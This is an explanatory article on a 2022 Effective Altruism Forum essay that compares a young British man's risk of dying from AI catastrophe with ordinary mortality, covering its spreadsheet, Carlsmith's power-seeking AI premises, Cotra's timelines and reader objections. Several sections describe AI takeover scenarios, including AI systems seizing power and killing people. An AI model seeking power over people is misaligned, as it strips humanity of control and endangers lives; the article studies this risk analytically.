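# "My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk" (EA Forum, July 2022): the calculation, its reception and the case for AI safety without longtermism

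## What the post claimed and why it was written

*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* is a short essay on the danger that artificial intelligence poses to people alive today. "X-risk" is short for existential risk. The author, a 23-year-old man living in the United Kingdom, used the pseudonym AISafetyIsNotLongtermist. He posted the essay on 4 July 2022 to the Effective Altruism Forum and, about an hour and a half later, to LessWrong, two discussion sites with overlapping readers and a long-standing interest in AI risk.

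The author put his chance of dying because of AI in the next 30 years at 3.7%, and his chance of dying from anything else at 5.3%. The AI figure combines Ajeya Cotra's report on when advanced AI might arrive with Joseph Carlsmith's report on how likely it is to end in catastrophe. The other figure comes from official British mortality tables. The two add up to 9%, so he reckoned that if he died before his mid-fifties, there was about a 41% chance that AI would be the reason.

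In this calculation, ordinary causes combined are still a larger risk than AI. The title follows from the numbers only if AI is compared with each cause separately, because the total includes cancer, heart disease, suicide, road accidents and everything else that the tables count. The author says no single cause accounts for more than a quarter of all deaths. On that assumption, his largest ordinary risk is at most about 1.3%, well below the 3.7% for AI.

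### The ideas behind the essay

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. The causes it supported early on included malaria bednets. By 2022 it was also putting a lot of money and talent into AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. The main worry is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

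AI x-risk is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Such an event could be extinction or a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. The author counted every existential catastrophe from AI as one that would kill him, which some readers disputed.

The philosopher William MacAskill, replying to Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), defined longtermism as the view that protecting future generations should be one of today's main moral priorities. Strong longtermism holds that it should be the top priority. MacAskill said he preferred to promote the weaker version, partly because he was more confident in it.

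Longtermists disagree most sharply with people who hold a person-affecting view, under which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. The narrow form of this view counts only people who already exist. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian parliament, explains what this means for extinction. On a strict person-affecting view, extinction is terrible because of what it does to people alive at the time, but it cannot harm people who never exist. The rival "total view" adds up all wellbeing, whoever has it, so extinction also destroys the value of every worthwhile life that would have followed.

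By one estimate that Leigh cites, future people could outnumber everyone born so far by a billion billion to one. If those people are given full weight, even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs almost any good one can do in the present. This is a powerful, if strange, argument for working on AI safety.

### The complaint

In 2022 that argument was becoming central to EA's public image. In April Alexander, a widely read blogger, had remarked on how prominent the word "long-termism" had become in the movement's branding. His examples were the Long-Term Future Fund, the FTX Future Fund (financed by a cryptocurrency fortune) and *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's book arguing for longtermism, which was due that summer.

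AISafetyIsNotLongtermist had a pet peeve about people describing AI safety as a longtermist cause, which he thought did real damage. He had watched newcomers, for instance in the introductory courses that EA groups call fellowships, meet the subject through longtermism and get stuck debating it. They argued over whether future people matter at all, over total utilitarianism (the theory that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, so that adding happy people counts as an improvement), and over whether multiplying tiny probabilities by vast payoffs is a sane way to make decisions.

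That last worry is usually called Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that handing it over has the higher expected value even if he is almost certainly lying. Most people feel that something is wrong with this calculation. A newcomer may well suspect the same trick when told that AI safety matters because of a small change in the odds for countless future people.

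The author was exasperated that winning these disputes was not enough. Newcomers who accepted longtermism still needed to hear the arguments that AGI might arrive soon and might be dangerous, because longtermism alone gave them no reason to work on AI in particular. He thought those arguments made the philosophy mostly unnecessary. A risk of 3.7% is about 1 in 27, slightly more likely than rolling a double six. The estimate may be flawed, but it is too high to dismiss as a Pascalian appeal to a tiny probability.

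He also complained that the longtermist label made the danger sound abstract and far off. He believed the danger would plausibly affect him, his loved ones and most people now alive.

The essay therefore contains no new evidence about AI, and its author did not claim to offer any. When a LessWrong reader questioned the statistic, AISafetyIsNotLongtermist answered that the point was "just kind of obvious" to anyone who accepted the two reports. He said he had chosen the phrase about dying young because it was "emotionally visceral", and that he meant it to emphasize the point, not as a logical argument.

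### Three claims

The essay makes three claims, and a reader can accept one of them without the others.

In the title, the author claims that AI is his own most likely single cause of early death. The claim rests on a calculation, which is only as reliable as the forecasts used in it. He kept his own guesses out of the headline figure of 41% to show what followed from beliefs that were already mainstream in EA. Someone who rejects those beliefs has no reason to accept the figure.

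The more general claim in the pseudonym is that one can have strong reason to care about AI safety without placing significant value on future generations. The author wrote that common-sense morality is enough if one accepts "a few empirical beliefs" about AI. Some of the argument in the comments came from an ambiguity that Vaughn Papenhausen, a LessWrong commenter, cleared up. Calling AI safety a longtermist cause can mean that longtermists have strong reasons to care about it, or that nobody else does. The author denied only the second claim. He agreed that AI safety looked "overwhelmingly sensible" from a longtermist perspective, and added that it also made sense from several others.

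This general claim holds up better than the title if the risk estimate is too high. If the true risk over 30 years were 1% instead of 3.7%, AI might drop below the largest ordinary cause of death on the author's list, which would make the title false. But a 1% risk to everyone alive would still mean about 80 million expected deaths, and people can care about those without a theory about the distant future.

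The remaining claim is that personal danger makes a better introduction to AI safety than longtermism does. As evidence, the author offered his experience with EA newcomers and the observation that some people are motivated more by a threat to themselves and their families than by a thought experiment. This is thin support for a claim about audiences in general. A mortality calculation can't settle the claim either, because a true statement about someone's risk of death may still scare them away or fail to interest them.

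### What the author did not claim

In a list of caveats, he asked whether the numbers would justify a selfish person working on AI safety, and answered "Probably not". He compared the case to climate change, where the problem may affect each individual a good deal but they can do very little about it.

In a made-up example, one person's career removes one ten-thousandth of the risk from AI. This lowers that person's own chance of dying, initially 3.7%, by less than four in a million, which is hardly a reason to choose a career. But if the same risk applies to 8 billion people and the catastrophe would kill them all, the career saves about 30,000 people in expectation, all of them already alive. The author's case is therefore altruistic, though it doesn't count future generations. He added that the comparison helped motivate him because it appealed to the side of him that thinks in terms of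 duty and virtue.

He answered "Eh, probably not" to the question of whether AI safety is clearly the most important cause on a person-affecting view. Settling that question would require knowing how tractable the problem is, how much good a given sum of money does there compared with elsewhere, and how many people alive today will still be alive when AGI arrives. He did expect AI safety to rank first for anyone who gave the long-term future some modest weight, say two to ten times the value of the present, rather than the factor of 10<sup>30</sup> used in longtermist arguments. He gave no calculation to support this hunch, but it does show that he disputed the need for astronomical numbers and did not object to caring about the future.

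### Earlier comparisons with everyday death

Others had already compared the risk of catastrophe with everyday causes of death, with mixed results. The best-known attempt was *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) wrote in it that, if one accepted an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. *The Atlantic* put the comparison at the top of an article, and other outlets also reported it. *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes, You’re Just Going to Die* (Geier, 2016), in *Fortune*, put an American's chance of dying in a crash at 1 in 9,395 in any year, or 1 in 120 over a lifetime. The annual figure is about 0.01%, less than a fifth of 0.1%, so the comparison holds if one accepts the assumed extinction risk.

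The trouble lay in the 0.1%. Peter Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, traced what had happened. The number came from the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change. Its authors had never estimated the risk of extinction. They had simply assumed a figure for a modelling exercise, as part of a discussion of how much weight to give future generations. A critic on the blogging site Tumblr noticed, the report's authors published an erratum that largely conceded the point, and *The Atlantic* corrected its article. (The correction gave the assumed risk as .01 a year, ten times too high, as Sandman could not resist pointing out.)

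Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, doubted that a sound number would have done much better. In his view, many people think that nothing can prevent a mass extinction, or at least nothing they could do themselves, and telling them how serious the danger is does not help with that. Others already find the prospect unbearable, and pressing it on them drives them further into denial. These are a practitioner's judgements about catastrophes in general, and no experiment has tested them on this particular message. Still, they are a reason not to be too confident that appealing to people's fear for their own lives is the best way to introduce the subject.

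Leigh (2021), in *What's the worst that could happen?*, used a much larger number. He reasoned that if humanity has a one in six chance of being wiped out in the coming century, a typical Australian is fifteen times more likely to die in a species-ending catastrophe than in a car crash. The publisher's description of the 2024 paperback applies the same factor of fifteen to a typical resident of the United States, and adds that death in such a catastrophe is thirty-one times more likely than murder. Road death rates in the two countries differ considerably, so the factor of fifteen cannot be exact for both. Using Geier's lifetime figure, the factor for an American would be twenty.

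Leigh credited the one-in-six figure to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, and likened it to playing Russian roulette once a century. Ord's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including kinds that people might survive, over a whole century, which is longer than most of Leigh's readers have left to live. Leigh still used the figure in his 2026 lecture, where he attributed about ten percentage points of it to AI that does not share human aims.

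The 2022 essay improved on these comparisons by considering both kinds of death for the same person over the same 30 years. Its author also set himself a harder test by comparing AI with all ordinary causes of death combined, where the others had used only car crashes. Like them, he compared a judgement about something that has never happened with a count of things that happen every day.

### The response

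The post found a large audience by the standards of the two sites. On the Effective Altruism Forum it received 239 points (a tally of votes for and against) and 62 comments. Only two of the many posts that link to Alexander's essay have a higher score. On LessWrong it received 61 points and 24 comments. These votes reflect interest and approval, but they don't show which of the three claims voters approved of.

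Ben Pace, replying on LessWrong, objected to the pseudonym AISafetyIsNotLongtermist. He disliked usernames that take a side in a local dispute, because he thought every later comment under such a name reminds readers of the dispute and pushes the site towards tribalism. The author called the criticism reasonable and said he did not expect to use the name again.

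## How the 3.7% and the 41% were calculated

Cotra and Carlsmith both wrote their reports at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist combined their forecasts with the British mortality tables in a spreadsheet and shared it so that readers could try their own numbers.

### When AGI might arrive

Cotra's 2020 draft report forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined the term more exactly, in economic terms, as AI that makes growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25. The essay's author treated the arrival of transformative AI as the arrival of AGI.

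Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train such a system, so Cotra estimated it from biological quantities, the "biological anchors". In the main version of her method, she estimated how much computation a human brain performs and assumed an artificial neural network of similar power. She then used measured relationships between a network's size and the data it needs to estimate the computation required for training. Other versions start from different biological quantities, such as all the computation a brain performs while a child grows up.

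Cotra then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve and how much developers would be willing to spend. According to Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she was asking when training would become cheap enough for someone to do it. She divided her probability among the anchors but, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, reserved 10% in case all of them were much too low. This gave her a probability for every year, with a median of about 2050. Her spreadsheet gave roughly an 8% chance by 2030 and 17% by 2036.

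### How likely it is to go wrong

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke one path to catastrophe into six premises, all about the period up to 2070. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power (scientific research, hacking and persuasion, for example), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

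- It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
- There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
- Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
- Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
- The problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
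- This is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. The essay already uses Cotra's forecast for whether and when AGI will arrive, so it needs only the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives. It therefore removes the first premise by dividing 5.1% by that premise's probability, 65%, which gives 7.9%.

Carlsmith asked readers to treat these numbers as very tentative. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. He would also have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that did not follow the six steps exactly. He left out other ways AI could cause disaster, such as people using obedient AI to do terrible things.

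### The ordinary risk of death

A life table lists the chance of dying at each age. The Office for National Statistics' *National Life Tables, United Kingdom* for 2018–2020 was the current edition when the essay appeared. It shows that 99,133 of every 100,000 boys live to 23 and 94,285 live to 53, so 4.9% of 23-year-old men die within 30 years.

The essay reports 5.3%, which is what the same table gives if one includes deaths at age 53, making 31 yearly rates instead of 30. The author started in 2022 and read off his totals at 2052, so he seems to have counted both end years. This small slip makes the ordinary risk look slightly larger, which works against the claim in his title.

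The table also describes a man who lives his whole life at the death rates of 2018 to 2020. The author expected medicine to lower those rates, especially if AI speeds up research.

### Combining them

For each year from 2022 to 2052, the author multiplied the chance that AGI arrives in that year by 7.9%, and then added up the results:

P(killed by AI by 2052) = sum over years of P(AGI arrives that year) × 7.9%

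Because the 7.9% is the same in every year, it can be factored out of the sum, and only the total chance of AGI by 2052 matters. A result of 3.7% implies that this total was about 47%, since 47% of 7.9% is 3.7%. That is close to what a median AGI date of about 2050 would give. The 41% is AI's share of all the deaths, or 3.7 / (3.7 + 5.3).

On LessWrong, the commenter nostalgebraist pointed out a mistake in the spreadsheet: the column for AI deaths includes men who have already died, while the column for ordinary deaths counts only men still alive at each age. If AGI arrives in 2045 and kills 7.9% of people, the spreadsheet takes 7.9% of everyone who was 23 in 2022, including the men who died in car crashes in 2030, so it counts a few deaths twice. The correct formula multiplies each year's AI risk by the chance of having survived until then. nostalgebraist made this change in a copy of the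 spreadsheet and reported that the ratio went down a bit.

Correcting for men who die of other causes first would make little difference, because about 95% of 23-year-old men live to 53. Even if every AI death came in the final year, the correction would only reduce the 3.7% to 3.5%, and the ratio from 41% to 40%. Ordinary deaths need a matching correction, since a man killed by AI in 2040 can't die of a heart attack in 2050, and this brings the ratio back to about 41%.

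The author replied that he had copied the yearly probabilities from Cotra's spreadsheet and that the numbers were too small for the correction to matter much. The source of the probabilities is irrelevant to the mistake, but he was right that its effect was small.

### What the formula takes for granted

Three assumptions matter more than this slip, quite apart from the question of whether an existential catastrophe would actually kill him.

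Cotra and Carlsmith forecast different kinds of system. Cotra's transformative AI has to multiply economic growth by ten. Carlsmith deliberately set a lower threshold than AGI and warned that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening. If so, 7.9% is probably too low for the more powerful systems in Cotra's forecast. Both estimated when building the system would become affordable, not when someone would have built it.

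The spreadsheet assumes that anyone AI kills dies in the year AGI arrives. In reality, developers would need time to train and deploy the system after they could afford it, and more time might pass before people lost control. If the whole process takes five years, only AGI that arrives by 2047 can kill the author by 2052. A straight line between Cotra's 17% for 2036 and the implied 47% for 2052 gives about 38% for 2047, which lowers his risk from AI to 3.0% and the ratio to 36%.

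The author also used the same 7.9% whether AGI arrives in 2025 or 2050, though he said he expected the danger to be substantially higher if it came early, because there would be less time to learn to make it safe. Correcting for this has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. For example, if we keep Carlsmith's overall 5.1% by 2070 and Cotra's timing, but set the risk at 15% for AGI that arrives by 2036, the risk for later arrivals must be about 5.3%. The chance of being killed by 2052 then rises to 4.2%, and the ratio to 44%.

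So these two assumptions about timing are worth a few percentage points each, and they partly cancel. The forecasts themselves matter far more.

### Other forecasts, same formula

By July 2022 one of the forecasts was already out of date. In May, Carlsmith had added a note to his report saying his estimate of the risk by 2070 was now above 10%, as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out. Carlsmith did not give new probabilities for the six premises. If the first premise stays at 65%, the risk given AGI roughly doubles, to at least 15.4%. If he had also become more confident that such systems would arrive by 2070, the increase would be smaller.

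Cotra revised her forecast about a month after the essay. She now gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She had decided that automating most AI research would be enough to set off the rest of the transformation, which is easier than automating nearly everything a remote worker can do. She had also found that her starting figure for how much computation a dollar buys was nearly ten times too low, and progress in deep learning had not stalled in the meantime.

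The author thought his published numbers were too low. His rough guess was a 25% risk if AGI is developed, with a median arrival date of 2040.

The table shows his result with each of these changes, with ordinary deaths kept at 5.3%. Cotra's 60% is for 2050 and the author's 50% is for 2040, so the values for 2052 would be somewhat higher.

| Forecasts used | AGI by 2052 | Catastrophe if AGI arrives | Killed by AI | AI's share of deaths |
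|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 47% | 7.9% | 3.7% | 41% |
| Carlsmith's low end (1% by 2070) | 47% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 12% |
| Cotra's revision | 60% | 7.9% | 4.7% | 47% |
| Carlsmith's revision | 47% | 15.4% | 7.2% | 58% |
| Both revisions | 60% | 15.4% | 9.2% | 64% |
| The author's own guess | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 70% |

Carlsmith's revised estimate, in the note from May, is enough by itself to make AI a larger risk than all ordinary causes together, so the author could have used it to make a stronger claim than the one in his title. At Carlsmith's low end of 0.7%, however, AI falls below the 1.3% that the author allowed for the largest ordinary cause, and the title may well be false. Readers later argued over whether a comparison with a range this wide is meaningful.

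### The same calculation in 2026

A man aged 23 in 2026 will be 53 in 2056. In the Office for National Statistics' *National Life Tables, United Kingdom* for 2021–2023, his ordinary risk of dying over those 30 years is 5.2%, up slightly from 4.9% in the table for 2018–2020. Counting an extra year, as the essay did, raises the 5.2% to 5.6%. The next edition would probably lower the risk slightly, because the Office for National Statistics' *National life tables* (2025) puts male life expectancy at birth at 79.1 years for 2022–2024, up from 78.8 for 2021–2023.

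Forecasts of AI have changed much more. Cotra has since moved to roughly a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032, but for a milestone well short of the transformative AI she originally forecast. During 2025, another forecaster pushed back the median date for AI that fully automates AI research and development from about January 2032 to January 2034. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has slightly shorter timelines than its previous edition. Its model was built to predict an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That could happen some time before AGI.

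None of these is a forecast of AGI by 2056, but they are enough to set bounds. For a low estimate, take the median of January 2034 and ignore everything after it, which leaves a 50% chance of AGI in the next 30 years. Combined with the original 7.9%, this gives a 4.0% chance of being killed by AI, and AI's share of deaths is 43%. For a high estimate, assume that AGI is certain to arrive by 2056 and use the essay author's 25%. AI's share is then 83%. (At this level the double counting that nostalgebraist noticed starts to matter. If AGI arrived in 2034, it would kill many men who would otherwise have died of ordinary causes later, and the corrected share is about 86%.)

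Only the dates in this update are new. The two risk figures are from 2021 and 2022, and both measure existential catastrophe, not extinction.

The update does make the result depend much less on timing. In 2022 the author had roughly a 50% chance of living to see AGI before his mid-fifties, and that alone halved his risk. For someone who accepts the newer forecasts and thinks AGI is almost certain by 2056, the risk of being killed by AI is about the same as the risk given that AGI arrives. If that risk is above 5.2%, AI is more likely to kill him than all other causes combined. If it is above about 1.3%, AI is still more likely to kill him than any single ordinary cause, by the author's estimates. For someone who gives AGI only a 50% chance by 2056, both thresholds double.

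### A whole life, and two years

The author chose a 30-year window. In 2023 a pseudonymous user of the Effective Altruism Forum simulated entire lives instead. The simulated person was born in 2001, lives in the United States and faces the ordinary death rates for American men until AGI arrives. The arrival dates came from the forecasting site Metaculus and had a median of 2034. In the simulation, if humanity survives AGI, it has an 80% chance of eventually solving ageing, after five years on average.

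AGI kills the person in 35% of the simulated lives. In 43%, the person lives until ageing is solved. Another 10% die before AGI arrives, and the remaining 12% die after it, nearly always because ageing is never solved. A reader called the five-year assumption almost certainly false, but it doesn't affect the 35%, since those people die when AGI arrives. The 35% comes from the modeller's pessimism about safety. About 90% of the simulated people live to see AGI, and it kills nearly 40% of them, roughly five times the rate in the 2022 essay.

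The modeller also tried what the post calls more conventional inputs. The risk given AGI falls steadily from 15% for AGI in 2023 to 1% for AGI in 2060, whereas the essay assumes a constant risk. AGI also arrives much later, with the median moving from 2034 to 2056. The post describes the new dates as twice as far off in one place and three times as far off in another, but three must be right, because the median goes from 11 years away to 33. With these inputs, most people's chance of being killed by AGI is only 1–4%. By the median date, the risk given AGI has fallen to about 1.3%.

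A shorter window has the opposite effect. A recent online exchange about donating 80% "while it still counts" included the claim that a 10% risk from AI over the next two years would be about 95% of a person's total risk of dying. That is correct if the person's ordinary risk over the two years is about 0.5%, which is typical of a British man in his mid-forties. For a 23-year-old man, the ordinary risk is only 0.11%, so AI's share would be almost 99%.

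## What "most likely reason to die young" means, and whether the numbers support it

The title claims more than the arithmetic supports. Getting from a 3.7% chance of catastrophe to "my most likely reason to die young" requires assuming that the catastrophe would kill him, that no other catastrophe is more likely to, and that death before 53 is the right outcome to consider. Readers questioned all three assumptions, and some also asked whether a guess about AI should be compared with mortality statistics at all.

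### Whether the catastrophe would kill him

Carlsmith estimated the chance that people permanently lose power to AI systems. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that this is not the chance of dying. Carlsmith mentions widespread destruction and even extinction as one route to that outcome, but he also notes that AI systems could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. In that case, people might lose a great deal but still live to old age.

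If the largest ordinary cause of death is at most a quarter of 5.3%, or about 1.3%, the title holds as long as the catastrophe has at least a 36% chance of killing him (1.3 / 3.7). Carlsmith's revised estimate of May 2022 raises the 3.7% to 7.2%, which lowers the required chance to 18%.

The author gave no source for the quarter, but official data roughly support it. According to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the leading cause of death for British men aged 20 to 34 is suicide, combined with injury or poisoning of undetermined intent, which accounts for 27.1% of their deaths. Applying that share to the whole 30 years would raise the largest ordinary risk to 1.4% and the threshold to 39%. Both figures are probably too high, because most of the deaths in those 30 years happen after age 35, when illness causes a larger share. The ranking also depends on how causes are grouped. The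 ONS counts cancers of different organs separately, and cancer might rank first if they were counted together.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* offers a guess at how many people would die if AI systems with aims their developers never intended seized practically all power. It estimates that about 50% of the people alive at the time would die in expectation, with a 25% chance of human extinction. Some would die in the takeover, because killing people may make it easier to win power or keep it. Others would die afterwards as the AIs expanded their industry, for instance by boiling the oceans. Keeping people alive through that expansion would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually control, so even a slight motive to spare people could prevent deaths from the expansion. The notes give a 70% chance that such a motive exists and is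 strong enough.

With a 50% death toll, the title's claim still holds, but not by a comfortable margin. The author's chance of being killed by AI falls from 3.7% to about 1.9%, and AI's share of his total risk of dying early falls from 41% to 26%. The notes are, by their own description, low-effort and very speculative. They count some drastic changes to a person's mind as death, and some of the deaths could come after 2052. One reader of the notes thought AIs were at most 10–15% likely to care about people even a little, which would make the death toll much higher. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found a middling toll implausible and expected either under 5% or over 95% of people to die. The author's own risk depends only on the average toll, so an even chance that everyone dies is as bad for him as the certain death of a random half of people.

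If only extinction counted, Redwood's 25% would put AI at 0.9%, below the largest ordinary cause. But extinction is a much stricter test than the post's title requires. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction, because human populations are scattered and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so AI would need some further way to kill the survivors. Whether it had one matters a lot for the future of the species, but has little effect on a young British man's chance of dying young, because he could easily be among the billions who died first.

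### Nuclear war

The most damaging objection came from a Forum commenter called Jack_S. The essay compares AI only with causes of death in the life tables, which don't include nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Jack_S estimated the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia at 0.39% a year, gave a Briton a 50% chance of dying in it, and entered both numbers in the essay's spreadsheet. Over 30 years, this gives a Briton about a 5.7% chance of dying in a nuclear exchange, which is higher than the risk from AI and slightly higher than the risk from all ordinary causes combined.

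The author conceded, saying he was surprised that nuclear war was even competitive with ordinary causes of death and that he had been thinking of estimates of existential risk, where AI usually dominates. A nuclear war that kills half of all Britons may barely change those estimates if humanity recovers, but it greatly reduces a Briton's chance of reaching 53. He added a caveat that the post had treated all other catastrophes as negligible, which he now called "a pretty suspect assumption". He also thought future pandemics were much more likely to kill 10–50% of people than to kill everyone, and said nobody should take the post as an argument for putting AI ahead of other global catastrophes.

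Many readers still voted to disagree with Jack_S. Another commenter guessed that they believed AI risk outweighs everything else. Jack_S replied that this might be true of existential risk, but was hardly true of the chance of dying young.

The 0.39% is much shakier than the concession suggests. It matches the original figure in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*, from 2019, which its author, Luisa Rodriguez, soon corrected to 0.38% and called "deceptively precise". She drew on three estimates that differ ninetyfold:

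- 0.9% a year, from a study of accidental war, which inferred the risk from past false alarms and other close calls.
- 0.24% a year, from a survey of 50 national security experts.
- 0.01% a year, from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

Their simple average is 0.38%, but it falls to 0.125% without the study of close calls. Rodriguez was unsure how to interpret the close calls. They may show that the world has been lucky, or that the checks work, since many of the incidents ended when officers found no other sign of an attack.

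Other forecasts are lower too. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. These figures cover wars anywhere, and the experts spread the risk fairly evenly over five regional conflicts, including those between India and Pakistan and on the Korean Peninsula. A Briton might well survive most of those. The paper also lists results from a 2022 forecasting tournament on the chance of nuclear weapons killing at least a tenth of humanity.

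Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group, addressed a question closer to Jack_S's. In March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters estimated a Londoner's risk of dying in a nuclear explosion during the next month. Their combined estimate was 24 in a million. Jack_S's numbers imply about 160 in a million for an average month.

The table converts these forecasts into a Briton's risk of death over 30 years. Samotsvety's forecast is already a risk of death. For the others, the table uses Jack_S's assumption that half of Britons would die. For Williams and colleagues, it also uses the assumptions that a quarter of the risk comes from war between Russia and NATO and that Britons would survive the other wars.

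| Forecast | Chance as given or annualised | Briton's risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Jack_S | 0.39% a year | 5.7% |
| Rethink Priorities, without the close calls | 0.125% a year | 1.9% |
| 2022 tournament, experts | 0.12% a year | 1.8% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 0.063% a year | 0.9% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | 5% by 2045 | 0.9% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | 1% by 2045 | 0.2% |
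| Samotsvety, if the risk of March 2022 never eased | 24 in a million a month | 0.9% |

Only Jack_S's figure exceeds the essay's 3.7%, so nuclear war does not clearly refute the title. But the comparison should treat both dangers alike. If the AI catastrophe also kills half of the people, the 3.7% falls to 1.9%, about level with two of the lower nuclear estimates. The ranking therefore depends on whose forecasts one prefers, and the table omits pandemics. The numbers can support a narrower title, that AI is more likely to kill him young than any cause *in the life tables*.

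### Dying young

nostalgebraist, who had found the slip in the spreadsheet, thought the headline statistic should not motivate anyone even if it was correct. Dying young is unlikely. If a person does die young, the cause is of course likely to be one of the things that kill young people. A bus is then a much better suspect than Alzheimer's disease, but nobody should conclude from this that they ought to worry more about buses and less about Alzheimer's.

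In the ONS figures, dementia and Alzheimer's disease were the leading cause of death in the UK in 2018, at 12.7% of all deaths, but they barely feature among men in their twenties, so someone who looked only at early deaths would miss them. nostalgebraist added that the essay's calculation would suit a person who valued every year until 2052 equally and put no value on his life after that.

The author had admitted part of this in the post, writing that looking only at early death had "juiced up" the numbers. Over a long enough period, the chance of dying from ordinary causes approaches 100%, while the chance of dying from AI can't exceed 7.9%. But the objection applies only to the 41%, not to the 3.7%, which is the risk of being killed by AI within 30 years and doesn't depend on his chance of dying young from other causes.

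He replied that early deaths deserve extra weight because they take away more years of life. He measured this in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count one year in full health as one. If he avoids dying of Alzheimer's, something else will kill him soon afterwards, whereas if he avoids being hit by a bus today, he probably has another 60 good years. He had not calculated the effect, but he expected AI to reduce a young person's life expectancy noticeably.

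A rough estimate, with no adjustment for health, bears him out:

- **AI:** On Cotra's original dates, AGI that arrives by 2052 arrives around 2039 on average. The author would be 40, with about 40 years left. A 3.7% chance of losing 40 years costs him 1.5 years in expectation, or about 0.7 years if the catastrophe kills only half of the people.
- **Ordinary causes before 53:** These cost about 2 years, since they are somewhat likelier and strike at a slightly later age on average.
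- **Dementia and Alzheimer's:** If he has the national 12.7% chance of dying this way, and such a death takes five years from him (my assumption would be generous for a man of 90), the cost is about 0.6 years.

By this measure, his loss from AI is more than twice his loss from dementia, though AI is less than a third as likely to kill him. Even the halved figure for AI is about equal to the figure for dementia. So there is a good reason to care about causes that kill young people, and nostalgebraist's example is less damaging than it looks. The 41% is still a poor way to express that reason, because it doesn't show how unlikely an early death is.

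A commenter on LessWrong argued that the loss from an AI catastrophe could be far larger than today's life expectancy implies, because someone who survives the first few years of AGI might live as long as they like. That may be so, but someone killed by a bus in 2030 would lose the same prospect. Very long lives would make every early death a greater loss and leave AI's share of the total loss from early deaths roughly unchanged.

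### Guesses beside statistics

One Forum reader objected that the post's main chart, by plotting the two risks together, suggests that the figures for both are equally reliable. The reader wrote that the mortality figures come from counting people who have died, while the AI figures are predictions of something that has never happened.

Another commenter wanted error bars on the 3.7% estimate of AI risk, and considered a factor of ten in either direction very modest for something so speculative. That would put AI's share of early deaths anywhere from about 6% to 87%. (The commenter first wrote 0.6%, and the author corrected the arithmetic.) The commenter saw no justification for the title given that range.

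The author's first reply was that the life tables are also a forecast, and a naive one, because they assume that medicine won't change and that there will be no great war or worse pandemic. This is true, but the likely error in the life tables is much smaller than the error in estimates of AI risk. Leon (2025) found that British drug-related death rates rose very steeply after 2010, and that at ages 25 to 49 Britain lost its old advantage over its peers in deaths from external causes. Yet a young man's 30-year risk of death rose only from 4.9% to 5.2% between the life tables for 2018–2020 and 2021–2023, while Carlsmith's low and high estimates for AI differ by a factor of about forty.

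His other reply is better. He argued that two probabilities of the same thing can be compared even if one is much less certain, and that people need such comparisons. He gave the example of a government that has to weigh nuclear war against mundane risks to its citizens. He also asked what a range of 0.5% to 50% would mean, since he was estimating a probability and not measuring a quantity. His best answer was that it describes where his estimate might end up if he thought about the question for much longer. The critic answered that it shows how little anyone knows.

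Both have a point. If the author thinks that with more thought he would settle on 0.37%, 3.7% or 37%, each equally likely, his risk today is the average, almost 14%. Wide uncertainty is therefore no reason to treat the danger as small, and may well be a reason to treat it as larger, but it is also a reason not to be confident about a ranking. The title's claim is wrong if 3.7% is about three times too high, which is well within a tenfold margin of error in each direction.

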